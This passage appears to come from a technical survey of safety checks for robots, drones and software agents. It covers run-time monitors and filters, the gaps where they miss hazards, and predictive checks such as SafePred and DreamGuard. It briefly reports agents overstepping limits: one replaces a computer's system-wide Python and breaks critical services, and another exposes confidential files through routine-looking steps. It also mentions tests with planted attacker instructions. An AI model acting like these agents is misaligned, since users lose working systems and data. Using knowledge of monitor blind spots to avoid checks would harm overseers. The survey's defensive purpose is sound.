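Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, over a fixed number of steps, an agent can earn the same expected reward by planning in the local model as in the full one. The theorem assumes that the influence is exact and that the other agents' ways of choosing actions are fixed. If the only reward is −1 for a crash, the expected reward is minus the probability of crashing, so the lowest achievable crash risk is the same in both models.

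Exact influences are usually impractical to compute, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with time. Congeduti and colleagues therefore study learned approximations and prove that

loss ≤ 2h² · |R| · max ‖I − Î‖

Here h is the number of steps, |R| is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and Î is the approximate influence. The last term is the largest prediction error after any possible history, where the error is the sum of the differences between the true and predicted probabilities.

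This bound is demanding for a safety check. With 20 steps and a penalty of 1 for a crash, 2h² · |R| is 800, so the bound guarantees that the approximation adds no more than 0.05 to the crash risk only if the prediction error never exceeds 0.0000625. The drone would have to estimate the chance of a diversion to within about 0.00003 after every possible history. The bound is also hard to evaluate, because doing so requires knowing the true influence and searching through all the histories.

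Approximations can do much better than the bound suggests. In a simulation of the rover, a neural network's predictions led to nearly optimal behaviour after six passes through the training data, and losses were smaller when the average error was lower. Congeduti and colleagues argue that reducing the average error will often reduce the worst error too. This is less reassuring for safety, because the most dangerous histories, such as the first minutes of a storm, may be among the rarest in the data.

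Predictions can also fail when the agent changes its behaviour. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controls the traffic lights at one junction in a large city. A simulator of the junction plus a predictor of arriving cars runs much faster than a simulator of the whole city. But the predictor learns from data produced by an earlier version of the agent, and it may pick up correlations that disappear when the agent acts differently. In principle, conditioning the predictor on the right parts of the history avoids this. For the ravens, the history would have to include earlier flights, and the data would have to include busy days.

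#### Harm outside the objective

Neither the theorem nor the bound protects anything that the agent's reward leaves out. Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an agent also influences others, but set this aside as "irrelevant for best response computation".

In a traffic simulation that Congeduti and colleagues ran, the agent's goal was to minimise the number of cars waiting at its own junction. If it clears them by sending them into a jam at the next junction, its reward falls only through cars that later come back. The local model can predict all of this perfectly, and the theorem still holds. If the engineers added the neighbouring queue to the objective, the method would require that queue to be a local variable, and the jam would lower the agent's reward. Likewise, a local model of the flight over the paddock could leave out the horse with no loss of reward.

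### Adding detail near the danger

An engineer can also keep a rough model for most situations and a detailed one for the dangerous ones. Planners often save time by considering only the most likely outcome of each action and making a new plan when something else happens. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that stopping to plan can be dangerous. Their example is a robot that has a 10% chance of sliding off the pavement when it moves fast. If its model ignores sliding, the robot may have to work out what to do next while standing in the street.

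The method considers all possible outcomes in states that are likely to lead to a risky one, because adding detail once the robot is in the street would be too late. In other states, it considers only the most likely outcome. To decide which states need the detail, it solves 30 small sample problems and estimates the chance of reaching a risky state. If that chance is 25% or more, it considers all outcomes.

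The researchers compared this selective model with one that always used the most likely outcome and one that always used two outcomes. These are four of their 16 test problems, with the average number of times the agent reached a risky state without a plan:

| Problem | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes | Selective detail | Time saved by selective detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging an electric car | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 | 21% |
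| Racetrack, square | 21.20 | 16.30 | 9.03 | 94% |
| Racetrack, ring | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 | 94% |
| Sailing, large grid | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 | 97% |

The time saved is relative to planning with the full model. Selective detail beat the most-likely-outcome model in all 16 problems. It beat the two-outcome model in 13 and did worse in two, including the ring in the table.

Designers have to supply the features that mark a state as risky, and the full model has to contain the dangerous outcome. The threshold also matters. If it is 25%, a state with a 10% chance of leading into the street would fall below it, and the robot would plan there as if it could not slide.

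#### Representations trained for safety

The wax model had no temperature readings, but a learned world model can discard even something its camera shows clearly, if it learned its representation for another purpose. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block placed at random in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed.

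They compared three safety filters, each of which reads a representation and decides whether to allow a push or brake. The first used the planner's own representation. The second used a representation trained both to predict the ball's motion and to predict safety. The third had a separate encoder, trained only on labels that marked each action as safe or unsafe. The researchers set all three to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

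| Training of the representation | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the planner | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| For prediction and safety together | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| On safety labels alone | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

A block hazard is one that would not exist without the block. The filter built on the planner's representation accepted 15.3% of these and still met its overall target of 2%, because most hazards involved only the walls. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would not have known that the filter did not account for the block.

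The researchers confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same push hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner-based filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter trained on safety labels alone classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

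Mootz and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem from labelled logs. They group similar situations and actions into cells and measure the "overlap", the share of safe actions that fall in cells that also contain a hazard. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to reject every hazard in the log. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's representation and 44–46% for the one trained on safety labels alone. Smaller cells lowered both figures, but the planner's remained higher.

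The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. In the runs with the planner, the best filter allowed contact with walls in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters. A classifier of the same kind that was given the exact positions of the ball and the block rejected 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the safety-trained representation. The safety-trained representation probably also made the information easier to use, since having the right information does not fully explain its advantage.

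The safety labels marked contact with a wall or the block. If the ball could also have frightened something in the maze, those labels would not have trained the separate encoder to represent that effect.

### Drawing the boundary by hand

Every method so far starts from a rule, an objective or a set of labels, and people have to write those. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins one stage earlier:

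1. Analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, such as an injury, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback returns.
3. For each command, they ask how harm could follow from giving it, withholding it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for the circumstances in which this could happen, such as missing or misleading feedback.

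For the delivery drone, the analysts might list "injury to anyone" as a loss, whereas a flight simulator would check for collisions. They would then ask how the command to fly a route could injure somebody on the ground. The obvious answers are that the parcel or the drone could fall on them. Someone who knows horses might add that the noise could make a horse bolt with its rider. In step 4, the analysts would find a gap in the control structure, because the operator gets no information about whether anyone is riding in the paddock.

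The broad list of losses gives the analysts a reason to look for the rider but does not guarantee that they will. A team with no experience of horses could follow all four steps and still consider only the falling parcel.

#### Writing down assumptions about others

A safety model for a car has to include assumptions about what other road users might do. The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that developers need to consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not set numerical limits.

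The braking assumption has direct consequences for the distance a car must keep. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, and the car behind takes t seconds to respond. If the car behind brakes at a rate b and the car ahead brakes at B, which is at least b, the car behind needs a gap of

v · t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

At 30 metres per second, with a response time of one second and b at 6 metres per second squared, the gap depends on B as follows:

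| Assumed braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 30 m |
| 8 | 49 m |
| 10 | 60 m |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 105 m |

A developer who assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² will approve a gap of 50 metres. If that car then brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind will hit it even though the gap passed the check. A gap of 105 metres would prevent this, but on a busy motorway other cars would keep moving into it. The developer therefore has to accept some limit, and writing it down lets a regulator or a rival engineer dispute it. In Tempe, the assumption that nobody had a goal of crossing mid-block was built into the software's design, where it was much harder to notice.

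Engineers can also record a dependency before they understand it. *A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence* (da Silva Oliveira, Deantoni and Ferry, 2026) describes a small robot that finds its way by following signs. Its original design covered its sensors and motors but left the surroundings mostly implicit. The engineers then wrote down that sign detection depends on the lighting, the transparency of the walls and a setting in the vision software, without giving a formula. Simulations that vary these factors can later supply the formula and show that a factor hardly matters, but the first list of factors still comes from the engineers.

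### Adding variables after a failure

An engineer can start with too few variables and let failures show what is missing, rather than choosing all the variables in advance. Clarke's *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* traces this approach to a method Kurshan developed for checking systems made of many interacting processes. The procedure begins with a few variables that are close to the safety rule in the dependency graph, and lets every other variable take any value at any time. If the checker finds a way to break the rule, the engineer tests whether it could happen in the detailed model. If it couldn't, the alarm was false, and the procedure adds variables to rule it out.

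A first model of the drone might contain only its position. The checker would report that the wind could carry the drone across three cells into a wall. In the detailed model, the wind never moves the drone more than one cell, so the alarm is false and the wind is added to the first model. The process ends when no alarms remain or when one is real.

False alarms can be very common at the start. When Biere and colleagues checked 20 rules on parts of the microprocessor, they did not model the rest of the chip and allowed any input. The checker found violations of 12 rules. After consulting the circuit's designers, the researchers concluded that every violation involved inputs that could not occur. The other eight rules held under any input, so they would also hold in the real chip over the same number of steps.

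These omissions made the check too strict, because it allowed a missing variable to take any value. In a flight simulator or a learned world model, a missing object normally has no effect on the predictions, so leaving it out makes the check too lenient. If the simulator omits a crane, for example, the check can approve a drone's path that the crane could swing into. The model can then be refined only after an accident, and no detailed model exists to test it against.

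After an accident, designers also have to decide how broad the fix should be. After the crash in Tolleson, Amazon added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. A narrower fix would have covered only cranes, and a wider one would have covered anything tall that can appear between two scans, including a balloon on a rope. All three would have prevented a repeat of the crash, but they differ in which new crashes they would prevent.

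The operator may never learn of harm that the model leaves out. The rider in the paddock would have to connect the fall with the drone, find out who operated it and complain.

### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What people must supply | What it cannot add |
|---|---|---|
| Cone of influence | A safety rule and a record of dependencies | A harm missing from the rule, or a dependency missing from the record |
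| Influence-based abstraction | An objective, the direct outside influences, and a way to predict them | Harm outside the objective |
| Selective detail in planning | A full model and the features of risky states | Outcomes missing from the full model |
| Safety-trained representation | Labelled examples of harm, and sensors that show its causes | Harms without labels, or causes the sensors miss |
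| STPA | A list of losses, a map of who controls what, and people who know the setting | Scenarios that nobody thinks of |
| List of assumptions | Kinds of behaviour to consider and a limit for each | Behaviour beyond the limits |
| Refinement against a detailed model | A safety rule and the detailed model | Anything missing from the detailed model |
| Refinement after an accident | An accident that somebody notices and reports | Harms that have not happened yet |

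Only STPA or a report of the accident could have led someone to list harm to the rider in the paddock. The other methods become useful once that harm is listed. If a rule mentioned the rider's safety, a dependency trace would lead from the rider to the horse, then to the noise, and then to the height of the flight. It would get that far only if somebody had recorded that horses react to noise.

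## Detecting that an action reaches beyond the model

An omission that nobody noticed during design can still show up while the machine is running, because the sensor readings stop matching the predictions. The water-tank shield no longer protects anything at that point, but a run-time monitor detects the mismatch and switches control to a fallback.

### Checking each step against the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a run-time monitor from a safety proof. The proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and shows that every state the model can reach from a safe start is also safe. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between the last two measured states. If it could, the new state "inherits the safety proof", as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) puts it, which applies the method to self-driving cars.

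The running example is another water tank, which must never overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the net flow into the tank and ε the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any flow from −1 litre a second up to (m − x)/ε, which would just fill the tank by the next decision. If the level is x before a step of t seconds and x⁺ after it, the monitor requires all of the following:

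- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f · t
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres, the level is 97 and decisions come every four seconds. The controller may then add up to 0.75 litres a second. If it adds 0.5, the level should be 99 at the next decision. A reading of 99.8 would mean that something outside the model, perhaps a leaking valve, had added water. A practical monitor allows some deviation from the expected level, because the model ignores small disturbances in the pipes.

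A theorem prover works out in advance a set of conditions that guarantee a step fits the model, so the machine only has to do simple arithmetic to check each step. The conditions may be stricter than necessary and cause false alarms.

It would be simpler to monitor the safety rule itself, but the rule is broken only when the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex therefore uses three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
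|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action | Whether the proved controller could have chosen this action |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action | Whether a deviation of up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe |
| Model monitor | After the action | Whether the measured change fits the model |

Suppose the prediction monitor assumes a leak of at most 0.2 litres a second. It permits the flow of 0.5, because the level could reach only 99.8. If it assumed a leak of up to 0.3, it would block that flow, because the level could reach 100.2. A burst pipe that added 2 litres a second would raise the level to 107 before the model monitor ran again. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ arbitrarily from the model.

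The monitors compare only the quantities in the model, which here are flow, level and time. If the tank drained into a neighbour's cellar, every reading would still fit the model and the proof would still hold, since it covers only overflow.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to camera images. A trained object detector finds the objects that matter for safety and passes their positions to a controller monitor. In four simulated environments, the agents never entered an unsafe state, even while learning. The proof assumes that the detector's position error never exceeds a known bound and that the model of the safety-relevant motion is correct. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which seems fair for a known obstacle in good light, but the monitor doesn't account for objects the detector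 wasn't trained to find.

### Staying safe under several models

If engineers are unsure which model is right, they can use several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It removes every candidate that cannot explain the last measured change.
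2. It lists the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. The agent chooses an action from that list.

Engineers create the candidate models by editing a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move. One simulation includes a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step into a crosswalk. With a candidate for each possibility, the car must prepare for both until the pedestrian's movements rule one out. In Tempe, Uber's software had no candidate in which somebody crossed mid-block.

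Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the original candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training episodes, it never crashed and earned more reward than an earlier method, which crashed 204 times. The agent can also favour actions that help tell the candidates apart, which removes unnecessary restrictions sooner.

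The frozen-lake experiment from *Fear Field* shows how the assumption that one candidate model is accurate can fail. Suppose the robot has two candidates, one in which each action moves it one square and one in which each action moves it two. At first it avoids any move that could end in a hole under either model. Its first move rules out the two-square model, and it then crosses the lake normally for 350 episodes. When the ice turns slippery, the first slide rules out the one-square model too, leaving no candidates.

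The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining candidate. When none remain, every action meets that condition, so the robot would be in the same position as the tank shield after a mismatch. The theorem excludes this case, but a designer who cannot rule it out should have the robot use the fallback when no candidates remain. In a variant for tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates at the start of each stage. Restoring them would help the robot only if the ice changed between stages.

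### Monitors for systems that involve chance

One measurement can refute a model that predicts an exact water level, but not a model that gives the drone a 5% chance of a diversion. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, instead learn a range for each probability from recorded runs. Their monitor then estimates the risk after a sequence of observations τ as

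risk(τ) = max P(violation within h steps | τ)

where the maximum is over all the models whose probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The ranges start almost as wide as 0 to 1 and narrow as data arrive. To save data, the method collects more samples near the observations for which the highest and lowest possible risks are furthest apart.

Skurka and colleagues compared this monitor with an ideal one that had the true probabilities. Their simulated tasks included a plane landing while vehicles crossed the runway, and one robot avoiding another. In one version of the robot task, a monitor that used a single best estimate of each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor with ranges almost never did. On the largest airport tasks, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the researchers draw no strong conclusions from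 those results.

With unlimited data, the ranges converge on the true probabilities if the learner has the same states as the real system. The researchers also tested versions in which they withheld some of the variables, so this guarantee no longer applied. In a game of snakes and ladders, the monitor then substantially underestimated some risks, though less often than the single-estimate monitor did. The researchers saw no comparable underestimates in their other tests. The monitor's output does not indicate whether a missing variable has made its estimates too low.

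The ranges are wide where data are scarce, so their width doesn't show whether the model lacks a variable. In the drone grid without a weather variable, a year of flights would presumably narrow the range around the misleading 9% average.

### Disagreement between predictors

A robot that works from camera images usually has a learned world model instead of equations, so there is no proof from which to derive a monitor. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained such a model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict an entry into the region, the predicted images wrongly showed the car jumping out to a safe place.

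The predicted final position looked ordinary, so a test for unusual states could have missed the error. The UNISafe method instead tests whether the transition, the combination of the current state and the action, is unusual. It trains an ensemble of five or ten small neural networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar for transitions like those in the training data and to differ for others.

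Each network outputs a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The disagreement score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted curves) − average of H(each predicted curve)

Here H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a curve is. The subtraction removes the randomness that all the networks expect and leaves their disagreement. Suppose two networks predict how far a gust will push a drone, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres:

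| Predicted distances | Score u |
|---|---|
| 10 m and 10 m | 0 |
| 10 m and 14 m | 0.38 |
| 10 m and 30 m | 0.69 |

This calculation doesn't use the true distance. If both networks predict 10 metres and the gust pushes the drone 30 metres, the score is still 0.

UNISafe counts any transition that scores above a threshold as a failure, as it does a toppled tower. It then works backwards from both kinds of failure, much as a shield does from its unsafe states, to learn which states make failure unavoidable. It also learns a fallback policy that steers away from those states.

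#### What the threshold guarantees

The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, using recordings kept out of the training data. In a simulated block task, they had 100 such recordings. For each one, they found the score that 95% of its transitions did not exceed, then set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these 100 scores. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions will score at or below the threshold.

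This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but it does not establish what share of unfamiliar transitions will exceed the threshold. Even an infinitely high threshold, which would never raise an alarm, would satisfy it.

In a test with the simulated car, the filter classified about 5% of the unsafe states as safe at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased that share to 56%, even though the guarantee about familiar transitions held at least as well as before. Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only familiar data, and that the model may still mispredict a transition that the filter classifies as familiar.

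#### How well the filter worked

In the simulated block task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a score that includes expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

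The last filter had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished because it also reacted to ordinary randomness.

The researchers then used a real robot arm to play Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The difference is large, but the blocks were arranged in nearly the same way each time.

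UNISafe helped more when the training data left out more. In another test with the simulated car, the researchers added random drives to 1,000 expert drives that always stayed safe. With 50 random drives, UNISafe told safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, while the filter for known failures scored 0.84. With 500 random drives, both scored 0.97.

#### Agreement on a wrong prediction

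Disagreement is a poorer guide when the model predicts many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a common type of world model on four simulated control tasks, with predictions 50 steps long. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its usual level, while the predicted body positions kept moving further from the true ones.

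The predictions seemed to drift back to situations common in training, where the networks agree. They also overestimated the rewards the agent would earn. Berger and colleagues suspect that better measures of uncertainty would not fix this by themselves. The model's errors shrank when it received new observations along the way, which suggests comparing predictions with observations as the robot moves.

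### Widening the margin after an error

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a filter that compares predicted states with observed ones. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, and an encoder then infers the actual latent state from the new observation. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter uses recent errors to set a margin around its next prediction, looks for the least safe state within the margin, and switches to a fallback policy if that state is too dangerous.

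The filter adjusts its margin to keep the error outside it on a target share of steps, α. It sets the margin so that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors would fit inside, and updates αₜ after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. The researchers used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Starting from 0.2, one miss lowers αₜ to 0.16, so the next margin has to cover 84% of past errors instead of 80%. A step without a miss raises αₜ by only 0.01. The margin also has an upper limit, set from calibration recordings, and each run starts at that limit because there are no errors to learn from yet.

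#### A slippery patch and a thrown tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested a simulated car with a patch of ground where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed on the patch and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned from data without the patch, and they made the same wrong prediction. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch, and the adaptive filter steered the car away in time.

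They then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures. When they disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled, and the adaptive filter completed the most tasks.

In hardware tests, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed successful and failed throws under each filter, 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented many of the failures. When the model received old images, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. Old images look familiar, which probably explains why the networks kept agreeing.

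#### A limit on misses

The filter's guarantee is about how often the error exceeds the margin. For the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the share of such steps in a run of T steps is no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

The 0.2 is the target, the 0.1 comes from the upper limit on the margin, and 17/T allows for the time the filter needs to adjust. In a run of 100 steps, the error could exceed the margin on 47 of them without violating the guarantee. The settings for the real arm were looser, allowing the error to exceed the margin on 62 of 100 steps, under a guarantee that holds with a probability of only 75%. These errors could also occur at the most dangerous moments.

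The theorem's guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration recordings, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### What each detector misses

The table compares the five methods on four kinds of omission. "Proved" and "reported" refer to the sources' results, and "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from how the methods work.

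| Method | Wrong dynamics | Unfamiliar input | Missing variable, familiar input | Effect that never reaches the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex monitors | Alarm at the next check (proved) | Alarm only if a modelled quantity departs from the model (inferred) | No alarm until a modelled quantity departs from the model (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) |
| Set of candidate models | Safe if one candidate is accurate (proved) | Same as ModelPlex (inferred) | Safe only if a candidate allows for the variable's influence (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) |
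| Markov monitor with ranges | Cautious where data are scarce (reported), but no alarm for a change in the dynamics (inferred) | No place for a reading outside its list (inferred) | Underestimated risk in one task (reported) | No alarm (inferred) |
| Ensemble with a threshold | Missed the slippery patch (reported) | Often caught (reported) | No alarm (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) |
| Adaptive filter | Caught after the first errors (reported) | Caught when predictions failed (reported) | No alarm until predictions fail (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) |

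The last column follows from a limit on any detector that works from sensor readings. If two flights over the paddock produce identical readings but the rider falls during only one of them, the detector must give the same result for both. A better threshold or a larger ensemble cannot change this.

The same argument applies to a missing variable until it affects a reading, as with the temperature in the wax experiment. Similarly, in Tolleson, a monitor that compared only the drone's position and speed with its planned route would have found a good match until the drone hit the crane's boom. An alarm at that moment would have been correct but too late to prevent the collision.

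The adaptive filter can also miss wrong predictions because it measures errors between latent states. If the encoder discards something the camera shows, as the planner's representation did with the block in the maze, the filter may measure no error when a prediction about it is wrong.

More experience can remove an alarm. An ensemble's predictions might disagree on the first flight over a paddock because the scene is new. After 50 such flights, all recorded as safe because nobody reported a fall, newly trained networks would probably agree. The score would then be low, although the risk to riders would be the same.

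An ensemble and an adaptive filter are useful together because disagreement among the networks can stop an unfamiliar action before it happens, while the prediction error catches mistakes on which the networks agree. To detect the fall, however, the operator would need a new source of information, such as a camera covering the paddock or a phone number for complaints.

### What to do after an alarm

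An alarm is easiest to handle when it comes before the action has any effect. The monitor described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sits between the controller and the motors, so it can reject a command and send a safe one instead. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a fallback can recover from a violation if the machine can still discard or undo the action that caused it. The drone can discard a command that has not reached the motors, but it cannot undo dropping a parcel.

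An alarm from a model monitor means that what happened did not fit the model. ModelPlex takes its fallback from the controller verified using that same model, so the fallback is provably safe only if the deviation stays within the assumed bound. For example, the inlet can be closed in time if the leak is 0.2 litres a second, but not if the pipe bursts.

UNISafe learns its fallback inside the same world model whose predictions are in doubt. Seo and colleagues therefore have the robot halt and ask for help if the fallback action's score is also above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

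Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task does less harm than a failure, because failures are irreversible and an unfinished task leaves everything intact. That is true for a robot arm holding a globe beside a vase, but a drone cannot simply halt in mid-air, and hovering drains its battery.

Driverless taxis in San Francisco have caused problems both by stopping where they were and by pulling over. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many side impacts, but this time the car needed to stay still. The following month, Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar crash.

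On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send its staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer.

Stopping to request help is a cautious choice for one car at one dark junction. But if ten staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer only 20 a minute. When 200 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes. A simulation with a single car would show a wait of 30 seconds.

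## Simulating a software agent's action before it runs

A software agent, unlike a drone in mid-air, can usually pause for several seconds before it runs a command. During that pause, a safety check can have a second language model predict what the command will do.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, illustrate the need for this with a case they observed. To get a Python project running, an agent changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A check that considered only the immediate result would probably allow the change, because it gets the project running. The agent could have avoided the damage with a virtual environment, which keeps a separate version of Python for one project.

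### How SafePred vets an action

SafePred is a predictive safety check for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its safety model is a general-purpose language model with a long set of instructions, and it handles each proposed action as follows:

1. The predictor receives a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its last seven steps and a list of written safety policies.
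2. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen.
3. It writes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, block later steps or cause something irreversible.
4. It compares both predictions with the policies and lists the ones the action would violate.
5. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs.
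6. Otherwise, the predictor explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The long-term prediction is a direct judgement about the outcome. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate the later steps one by one, because errors would accumulate and the screen may change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

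In one test, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights and type the placeholder "password" at the prompt. The predictor reported that the password could end up in logs or saved scripts. After this feedback, the agent waited at the prompt for a person to type the real password.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and WASP, a set of tasks on websites where an attacker has planted instructions for the agent to follow. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges each action by the current situation without predicting its consequences.

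| Tasks and measure | No check | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, complied with policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, complied with policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

These are large improvements, and the agent also completed more tasks. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and tripled the running time.

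The results provide much less evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for predicting at all. The researchers classified 44 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. Without any check, the agent complied with the policies in 41 of them (93.2%). HarmonyGuard had the same rate, and SafePred reached 100%, a difference of three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests mostly measure immediate violations.

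#### What lies outside its boundary

SafePred's predictions depend mostly on the screen, the recent steps and the policy list. A warning that appeared ten steps ago is missing from the predictor's input unless it is still on the screen or in the plan. Background services usually don't appear on the screen. A language model may have learned that operating systems often depend on their built-in Python, so it can predict some consequences that its input doesn't show. But it cannot infer from general knowledge that this particular computer runs a payroll script that needs the old Python version.

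The policies matter most, because SafePred calculates the risk score only from policy violations. If the predictor correctly predicts that the upgrade will break the payroll script, but no policy covers damage to other programs, the score gives no reason to block the upgrade. SafePred adds a general policy that every action must serve the user's task, but the upgrade meets that requirement.

In the experiments, the policies came from the papers that introduced the tests, so the harms they listed closely matched those in the tests. An office that installed such a check would have to write its own policies. Chen and colleagues conclude from their failure cases that the quality and clarity of the policies limit how well the check can perform.

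### A smaller and faster predictor

When each check takes several seconds, the delay adds up over a long task. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written predictions with a small neural network that takes about 25 milliseconds per check. *DreamGuard* is closer in design to the learned world models used on robots than to SafePred.

DreamGuard compresses the agent's history into a fixed-size list of numbers, which it updates after every step. For each proposed action, it predicts the next list and calculates two scores from it. One estimates whether the action is hazardous now, and the other whether the sequence so far is heading towards a hazard. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that exposes confidential data through three steps that each look routine. It finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it.

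To train the second score, the researchers labelled the first hazardous step in each recorded run and gave the steps before it a target that shrinks with distance:

target = exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

Here d is the number of steps until the hazard, and ρ sets how quickly the target shrinks as d grows. If ρ were 2, the target would be 1 one step before the hazard and about 0.37 three steps before it. Steps beyond a set distance from the hazard get a target of 0.

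The check then returns "block" if the immediate hazard score is high, "hold" if the combined evidence is high enough to interrupt the agent, and otherwise "pass", which lets the action run. The researchers set the thresholds using safe runs only. As with the calibrated thresholds for robots, this limits false alarms on familiar tasks but doesn't guarantee how many hazards the check will catch.

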